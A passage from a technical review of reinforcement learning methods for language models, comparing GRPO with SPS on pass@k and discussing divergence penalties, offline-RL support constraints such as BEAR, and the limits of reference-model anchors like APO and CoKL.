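| Model and training questions | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, SPS | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 3,000 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| 1.5B, 5,000 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 36.0 | 45.3 |
| 1.5B, 10,000 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, 3,000 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
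| 7B, 5,000 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 50.7 | 48.7 |
| 7B, 10,000 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 47.3 | 51.3 |

SPS improved pass@128 in five of six cases but lowered pass@1 in four. The smaller model scored 3.0 at pass@1 and 40.0 at pass@128 before training, so it learned almost nothing from GRPO, which also reduced its coverage.

The imitation stage also seems unlikely to have much effect. Its learning rate was a thousandth of the one for reinforcement learning, and each stage lasted only four steps. With an optimiser such as Adam, a whole stage would move a parameter less than 1% as far as one reinforcement learning step. The differences may therefore come partly from chance, especially since each competition has only about 30 problems.

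### Stability and coverage need different measures

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that KL penalties did poorly. But it measured distance from the policy that sampled the answers, not from a stored reference model, so its results concern the stability of updates more than the protection of old abilities.

They argue that the gradient of a penalty matters more than the name of the divergence. The gradients of the KL penalties they analysed depend on the importance ratio. A token that rises from 0.001% to 0.1% has a ratio of 100, although the distribution has barely changed. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of only 0.81, although it has lost a fifth of the total probability. Their own penalty depends on the absolute change instead. For an update that moves a token further from its old probability, it multiplies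 the gradient by

1 − |p − p_old| / δ.

This method beat a KL penalty in all six training setups. But the best setting reported was δ = 12.5, which imposes almost no restraint. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the formula reduces an update by at most 8%. Training without any restraint also did well in some setups, though its accuracy fell in three of the six.

An absolute measure also protects rare alternatives poorly. If a valid token falls from 1% to 0.001%, the change is less than 0.01, so the penalty hardly changes. Ordinary clipping would stop penalising that token once its probability fell to 0.8% within a batch. The experiments measured average accuracy, not pass@k, so they would not reveal such losses.

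### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

The idea of limiting which actions a policy may take, without fixing how often it takes each one, comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed dataset. The program uses one value estimate to calculate the next, so an overestimate for one untested action spreads to other estimates.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) introduced BEAR, a method that restricts the policy to the support of the data, the set of actions that the dataset makes plausible. If a good action appears in the data 5% of the time, the policy is still allowed to choose it every time. BEAR checks approximately whether the policy stays within the support by using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of samples are. With few samples, this measure depends mainly on which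 actions occur and less on how often they occur.

A successor, *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), objects that this constraint is justified largely by experiment and prevents the program from learning about actions outside the data. It also reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets.

The first difficulty doesn't arise with a language model, because a program can list the reference model's top tokens. But BEAR's constraint is meant to keep a policy away from unknown actions, and a policy that always takes one familiar action satisfies it. APO instead uses a similar constraint to keep several options available, which the constraint can't guarantee.

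### What the reference model never finds plausible

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct path may lie outside the top eight tokens, but they argue that sampling would almost never find it. This is reasonable for any one path, but unlikely tokens are common in total. When Yao, Zhou and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 7.8% of the tokens had a probability of 1% or less, or about 78 in a 1,000-token answer. Some of these will fall outside the top eight, and if one leads to a correct answer, APO's pull gives it no support.

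The other anchors have the same limit. CoKL discards any rehearsal question that the reference model never answered correctly, and Li and colleagues note that their method has less to work with on harder datasets. Resetting the reference model could add newly learned solutions to the protected set, but it would drop any that the policy had already lost.

Protecting anything else requires information from outside the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* gets it from a second language model, which generates several solution methods for each training question. The policy then trains with all of them, while an additional term stops any one method from dominating. This improved scores by up to 13.4 points for Qwen models, though it only covers methods that the second model can generate.
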